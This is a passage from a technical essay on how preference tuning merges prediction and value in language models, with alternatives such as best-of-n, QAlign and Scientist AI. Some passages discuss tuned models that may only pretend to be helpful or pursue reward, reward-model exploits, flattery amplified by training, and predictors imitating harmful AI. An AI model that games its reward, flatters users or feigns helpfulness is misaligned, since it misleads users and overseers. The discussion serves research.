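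These probabilities rank the responses poorly. Y is more probable than X although most people prefer X, and X is more probable than Z although 80% prefer Z. The probabilities match the majority on only one of the three pairs, Y over Z. Ordering the responses by how many people put them first (Y, Z, X) would match it on two. The lottery makes Z rare because Z loses to Y, the most probable response. A response's probability depends on which other responses it is compared with, so even the best mixed policy doesn't rank responses by preference.

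Liu and colleagues also prove when Nash learning mixes responses. If some response beats every other in a majority comparison, the only solution puts all its probability on that response. Otherwise, every solution mixes at least three responses. Both results assume no ties and let the penalty for leaving the reference model shrink to zero. They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, and under their random models a single winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. But in the 60 to 40 case, X is a winner, so Nash learning gives it 100%, and the minority's response gets even less probability than under RLHF with a beta of 0.1. A cycle doesn't guarantee mixing either. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with win rates of 51% to 53% and gets all the probability.

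In general, the solution stays within the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside it. Responses outside the group all get zero probability, so the policy doesn't rank them. The game handles reworded copies better than choice shares do. In the nosebleed example, adding a copy of the most popular answer moved that answer out of first place. In the game, the two copies together would still have all the probability, because each beats every other answer head to head.

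Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether changing the prize in the game could produce preference matching instead. They replace the preference $P$ with some function $\Psi(P)$. If $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the solution always stays in the Smith set exactly when two conditions hold:

$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12), \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

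Many functions qualify, including the log odds, so this property doesn't depend on the exact prize. But Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function they consider learnable can guarantee a single solution equal to the target shares, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if people prefer X by 60 to 40, any game that always picks the majority's winner must give X all the probability, while preference matching must give it 60%.

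### When variety is worth having

A mixed policy helps only if the responses it mixes are worth giving. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety lost in training among all answers with the variety lost among correct ones. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests. On the last of these, almost all the variety that training removed came from wrong programs.

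However, getting the same answer repeatedly does not show that it is correct. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the most common of 16 answers was right less often than a single greedy answer, for every model tested. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of correctness when the models share errors. If three models each err on 20% of questions, all three are wrong on 0.8% of questions when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they make the same errors. In the second case, checking an answer with a second or third model catches no errors. Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the *Artificial Hivemind* researchers, raises this concern about shared blind spots in the Allen School article.

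In creative writing, the value of variety depends on how many responses someone reads. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo lost 63% of the base model's variety in stories, yet a judge model rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all the variety and were rated above the base model about half the time. A parent who wants one bedtime story should choose a model that writes well even if its stories vary little, while a magazine that receives a thousand submissions from people using the same model would benefit from more variety.

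Contested questions are the hardest case, because each lost answer may be one that somebody preferred. The Think version lost 78% of its variety on a set of conversations about values and disputed topics. But Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones. A model that always gave the same fair summary of a dispute would score as badly on variety as one that always took the same side.

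## Keeping prediction and value apart

Many of the problems described so far arise because one number is used to measure both how likely a response is and how good it is. A developer could instead use a base model's probability for how likely it is and a separate score for how good it is. A program would then combine the two only when choosing a response.

### What a merged number hides

Suppose an engineer gives a model inspection data and asks it to complete a sentence about whether a bridge is safe. The base model gives "safe" 20% and "unsafe" 80%. Raters who don't study the data prefer the reassuring answer, "safe," by 60 to 40. Under the RLHF formula with a beta of 0.1, their preference multiplies the odds of "safe" by about 58, so a perfectly tuned model gives it 94%. The tuned model would also give 94% if the base model had given 94% and raters had been indifferent. The engineer sees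 the same figure in both cases, although the data suggest the bridge is unsafe in the first and safe in the second.

Anyone who has the base model can in principle separate prediction from value by recovering the implicit reward, but in practice that reward is a noisy record of preference.

Merging prediction and value also spreads errors in the reward. If a reward model overrates a flattering phrase by 0.3, a perfectly trained language model with a beta of 0.1 makes that phrase about 20 times too probable relative to the alternatives. The language model then flatters users more and predicts less accurately how often people flatter each other. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that training amplifies such errors rather than averaging them out, because it favours the responses that the preference model overvalues.

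A separate preference model is easier to inspect and repair. Formenti and colleagues train one language model to write a response and another to write an alternative on which several preference models disagree as much as possible. People could then label those comparisons. In small experiments, with an artificial judge in place of people, this search found more cases where the preference models' average prediction was clearly wrong. A developer could retrain the preference models on the new labels and use them immediately, whereas a language model tuned on the old preference models would keep their errors until someone tuned it again.

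The last drawback is harder to establish. To predict a swindler's next sentence, a model must give a high probability to sentences that raters want an assistant to avoid. Training that makes such sentences improbable might therefore make the model's representation of swindlers less accurate.

### Simulators

*Simulators*, an essay that janus published in 2022, calls a model trained only to predict text a *simulator*, and the characters and events in that text *simulacra*. A failed exam is evidence about the student's knowledge, even though the laws of physics produced every stroke of the pen. Likewise, a wrong answer from a base model may reflect the character that the prompt called up and reveal little about what the model could produce with another prompt.

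The essay's central claim, the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power. A better predictor should therefore be better at imitating bad reasoners as well as good ones, because training rewards realism rather than correctness. On this view, people apply their values by choosing what to simulate. Someone who wants good medical advice leaves the predictor unchanged and writes a prompt that a competent doctor would plausibly answer.

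*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a strategy for using powerful models safely. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that collects text from the internet. Users can specify what the camera sees, such as a page with a certain title, but not facts about the world behind it.

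In one of their examples, they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. Claiming to solve the problem isn't the same as solving it. GPT-3.5 was already a tuned model, so the example only illustrates how a pure predictor might behave. Prompting can improve what a predictor writes, but somebody still has to judge the result.

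### Separating what is true from what people write

Even when kept free of preferences, the base model's probabilities are predictions of what people write, not beliefs about the world. In the nosebleed example, the base model gave "Tilt your head back" 50% because half of writers say it. The proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training text, the model learns only that somebody wrote it. Adding "only make true statements" to a prompt doesn't solve this, because people given that instruction still lie and make mistakes, and an accurate predictor would reproduce both.

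The proposed system, Scientist AI, would have a world model that generates explanations of the data and an inference machine that estimates how probable an answer is given those explanations. Both would work with statements that are either true or false. If a premise has a probability of 90%, and a conclusion has a probability of 80% given the premise, then the probability that both are true is 72%. The probability that a language model generates the sentences expressing that argument is far smaller and depends on their style and length. In Scientist AI, two wordings of the same claim could each have a probability of 72%, so they would no longer compete for probability.

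*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Most text in the training data would be recorded as a claim someone made, with its source and date. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses for the system to assess would be written as plain factual statements. The predictor could then be nearly certain both that many websites recommend tilting the head back and that the advice is wrong.

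A *scaffold*, ordinary code outside the predictor that people can audit, controls how predictions are used. Before releasing an answer, it queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. Suppose the probability is 3% with the release and 1% without it. The difference in log odds is about 1.1, so a scaffold with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. People choose the list of harms and the threshold, and they can change either without altering any prediction.

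This is the most thorough separation in the literature, but the support for it is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the data preparation must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it. Their safety proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and it doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

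### Can tuned models portray villains?

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading chat models can play wicked characters. They gave the models a profile and a scene for each of 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model then marked every departure from the character's personality.

| Type of character | Average score |
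|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so selfishness seems to cause more trouble than outright malice. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. GLM-4.6 had the best score for villains, although it ranked only tenth on a general chat leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of that leaderboard but ranked 16th of 18 for villains.

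Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but their experiment can't establish this because it includes only tuned models. A villain who manipulates people may be harder to write than a brave hero. Villains also made up only 2.6% of portrayals in the collection the characters came from, and models may have seen fewer of them in training. The results for single traits don't fit the safety-training explanation well either. The average penalty was 3.39 for manipulative villains and 3.43 for loyal moral paragons, and there is no reason to expect safety training to suppress loyalty. The judge was also a language model, so its own training may have biased its scores.

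A cleaner test would compare how well a base model and its tuned version predict dialogue that novelists wrote for villains. The closest existing comparison concerns games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that base models beat their tuned versions by nearly ten to one at predicting people's choices in games with several rounds, where people retaliate and return favours. The tuned versions did better on one-shot games and lotteries.

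### Can they portray people who are mistaken?

Teachers could practise on simulated students if the students held on to their mistakes realistically. A child who thinks that multiplying always makes a number bigger should not drop that idea because a teacher corrects a misread unit. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models playing students corrected their answers about equally often whether the feedback addressed the assigned misconception, addressed a different one or only said that the answer was wrong.

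Preference training may contribute to this by teaching models to agree with the user, but some of the difficulty exists before tuning. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models also struggle to set aside what they know when they play someone less educated. They make many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. The paper explores a two-model arrangement in which a supervisor model decides whether the character should know a given fact. If the character shouldn't, the base model tries again with an instruction to avoid that fact.

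In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to imitate a student with a particular misconception became worse at solving problems correctly, because the error spread to problems where it didn't belong. Mixing correct examples into the training data reduced the damage. Models trained as tutors, which had to learn the whole range of students' misconceptions, lost no accuracy. One set of weights can therefore hold both the right method and the popular mistakes, if the task makes clear which is wanted. This weakens the argument that a model must lose information about bad text to avoid producing it. The loss may depend more on whether training teaches the model when bad text is appropriate.

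### The case for a single model

Most chatbot users never see a probability and only want a good answer, but a poor estimate can still affect the answer they get. In the bridge example, 94% is a poor estimate of whether the bridge is safe, and this merged number also decides which sentence the model writes. Where the text is the only product, a poor estimate doesn't matter as long as the model writes the right sentence.

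Hubinger and colleagues discuss another defence of merging prediction and value, the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*. RLHF with a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian update, so a tuned model may still be a pure predictor, one that predicts how a text would continue under some condition, such as its author being very helpful. Merging would then change only the condition. They consider this plausible but uncertain. Even if the hypothesis holds, developers don't know which condition training has imposed, since "a helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" would earn the same reward. If it fails, training could produce an agent that pursues reward, and its outputs during training might look the same as a predictor's.

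Running two models costs more than running one, but a developer who tuned a base model already has it and needs to run it only when someone wants a forecast or a confidence estimate. Scoring a finished answer is also faster than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Cost is a stronger argument against designs that need a new kind of training from scratch, as Scientist AI does. Developers can also limit some of the damage within a single model, for example by using MARA to preserve variety.

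If users need a probability, they can ask a tuned model to state it in words. As the measurements above show, stated figures are sometimes much better than the model's own samples and sometimes badly overconfident. They also come from the same tuned model, so raters' tastes can influence them too. One way to check them is to work out the same probability by two routes. For any events $A$ and $B$,

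$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B)$$

Suppose a model gives rain a 30% chance, and a match a 60% chance of cancellation if it rains and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of cancellation must then be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. If the model gives 40% when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests frontier models with the general form of this rule, the law of total probability. It also cites earlier work in which models' stated probabilities broke even simpler rules, such as that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

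The last argument for merging is that pure predictors have their own dangers. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a predictor that imitates other AI systems. If someone asks for a brilliant research paper from the future, the most likely author may be an AI, perhaps one with harmful aims, and an accurate predictor would write what that AI would write. They recommend prompts that make human authors more likely. The 2025 Scientist AI paper adds that human text is full of deception and self-interest.

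Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. A published forecast that a bank will probably fail may cause a run on it, while a forecast that it is safe may keep it safe, so either forecast can come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that in Bengio and colleagues' design, the scaffold chooses between such forecasts. Bengio and colleagues require any choice made outside the predictor to follow criteria that people have written down in advance and can audit.

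These are good reasons not to publish whatever a base model produces, but weaker reasons to merge prediction and value, because a tuned model starts as the same predictor and may keep its tendencies. Bengio and colleagues also argue that rewarding a model for its effect on raters creates a pressure to steer people that training on prediction alone does not. A filter outside the model handles bad outputs more transparently, if it works.

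### Choosing the best of several drafts

The simplest working filter is *best-of-n* sampling. A program draws $n$ responses from a model, scores each with a reward model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. It changes neither model. The table applies this method to 16 responses to the nosebleed question, ranked once by the public's preferences and once by the nurse's scores.

| | A. Tilt head back | B. Short correct advice | C. Friendly paragraphs | D. It will stop |
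|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Best of 16, public's order | 0.1% | 44% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| Best of 16, nurse's order | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

C wins under the public's ranking whenever at least one of the 16 drafts is C, which happens 56% of the time. Replacing the public's ranking with the nurse's takes no training. The reference model still gives A a probability of 50%, so a health agency could use the same model to estimate how common the bad advice is.

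To see how far the method moves a model's output, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that have a lower reward than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $n-1$ drafts must all score lower, and any of the $n$ drafts could be the winner. Without ties, this gives the formula that Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, derive:

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\, u^{\,n-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

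The KL divergence from the reference model is the average of $\log(n\,u^{n-1})$ over the winning drafts. For the best of $n$ drafts, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 16 drafts, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. The formula gives an upper bound when responses can tie. Many drafts are identical in the nosebleed example, and the actual figure under the public's order is about 1.5 nats.

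The divergence grows slowly with the number of drafts. Generating 1,024 drafts takes 64 times as much compute as generating 16, but the divergence is still only 5.9 nats. No response can become more than $n$ times as probable as it was under the reference model, so if that model writes a good answer once in a million attempts, the best of 16 will be good at most 16 times in a million. This keeps the output close to ordinary text, but best-of-n therefore can't make good answers common when the reference model hardly ever writes one.

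### When more drafts make the answer worse

More drafts also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one draft in 1,000 gets the highest possible score because of a flaw in the reward model. The top-scoring draft will be one of these 1.6% of the time with 16 drafts and 64% of the time with 1,024. Researchers call this *over-optimization* of the reward.

Faria and Smith relate the number of drafts, $n$, to beta. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, taking the best of 16 drafts has roughly the same effect on the typical reward as tuning with a beta of 0.62. With 1,024 drafts, the equivalent beta is 0.32. Increasing $n$ therefore changes the target as well as the compute required, and makes the result depend more on the reward model.

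They observed the effect on school mathematics problems, using a reward model trained for that purpose and up to 4,096 solutions per problem. As the number of solutions grew, the error rate of best-of-n first fell and then rose. With a general-purpose reward model, it began to rise after fewer solutions.

### Sampling from the reward-tilted distribution

Faria and Smith's own method, QAlign, keeps beta fixed. It samples from the distribution that RLHF aims for, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, without training the language model. Like Karan and Du's power sampling, it keeps rewriting a draft from a random position onwards. It accepts each new draft, $y'$, in place of the current one, $y$, with probability

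$$\min\left(1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

If the program rejects the new draft, it keeps the old one. With a beta of 0.5, it has a 37% chance of accepting a draft of the same length whose reward is 0.5 lower. The length ratio corrects for longer drafts having more positions to choose from. The formula doesn't include the language model's probabilities because the rewriting step already accounts for them, so the method also works with commercial models that return only text.

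Extra steps bring the samples closer to a fixed target. If the draft that exploits the reward model scores 1 point above all the others, its share under a beta of 0.5 is about 0.7%, however long the program runs. QAlign then takes a majority vote over the drafts or, for open-ended tasks, picks the one most similar to the rest, so a rare exploit is unlikely to be chosen.

Faria and Smith compared methods on five tests of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, using 1,024 drafts per question from 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models.

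| Method | Model that writes the drafts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Before preference training | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by reward | Before preference training | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | Before preference training | 62.3% |
| QAlign | Before preference training | 67.1% |
| Majority vote | After DPO | 65.6% |

Best-of-n did worse than a majority vote that ignored the reward model. However, over-optimization is severe at 1,024 drafts, so the figure understates what best-of-n could achieve with fewer. QAlign's average lead over DPO came from competition mathematics and truthfulness, while DPO was ahead by less than a point on the other three tests. Still, applying a separate reward during generation worked about as well as training a reward into the model.

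QAlign requires considerable computation. It rewrites half a draft per step on average, so it generates about half as many tokens as drawing the same number of full drafts. But each step has to wait for the one before, whereas a program can write independent drafts in parallel. Faria and Smith put DPO training at about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, 1,024 QAlign steps on 200-token answers take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵, before counting the reward model. After roughly 11,000 questions, QAlign would have used more computation than the DPO training run. Training once and giving single answers would therefore be better for a chatbot with millions of users, while a laboratory with a few hundred hard problems might prefer QAlign.

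QAlign's drafts follow the same blend of probability and reward as a perfectly tuned model's, so their frequencies are no easier to interpret as beliefs. Its advantage is that it keeps the original model and the reward separate, so a developer can change beta or the reward for a single request and still get forecasts from the original model.

### Scoring unfinished text

*Reward-guided decoding* applies the score while the model is writing. In the ideal version, the program picks each token with probability proportional to

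$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{\beta}\right), \qquad V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ and $y_{\le t}$ are the text before and after adding the token, and the average is over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. With the exact $V$, this produces the same distribution as QAlign's target and needs only one draft.

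Nobody can compute that average exactly, so a second model has to estimate it from a fragment. This is harder than judging a finished answer, because a fragment like "Many people tilt their heads back" may begin either bad advice or a warning against it. It also takes longer, since checking 20 candidate tokens at each of 200 positions requires 4,000 evaluations, compared with 16 for choosing the best of 16 drafts. Each position also adds a chance of choosing the wrong token because of an error in the scores. Faria and Smith list several methods that combine such scores with beam search or tree search, but cite DeepSeek's report of significant practical limits. Yoshida and colleagues used a simple version of this approach, guiding a beam search with a classifier.

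### Which number to use

The best quantity depends on the task. In the table, "tuned" and "base" probability mean the response probabilities of those models.

| Use | Quantity wanted | Reason and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Tuned probability | The program samples from it, and nobody needs to compare the probabilities of different responses. |
| Confidence estimate | Base probability, added up over all wordings of an answer | It is usually well calibrated for short answers but not after long reasoning. A tuned probability needs recalibration first. |
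| Population simulation | Base probability | Shapira and colleagues found it better for repeated dealings between people, but worse for one-shot games and lotteries. |
| Idea generation | Base probability to propose ideas, separate reward to filter them | The base model supplies more variety, and the filter removes the bad ideas. |
| Selection among drafts | Separate reward | With many drafts, over-optimization becomes a risk. The implicit reward is a substitute when no reward model is available, and it did better on mathematics and code. |
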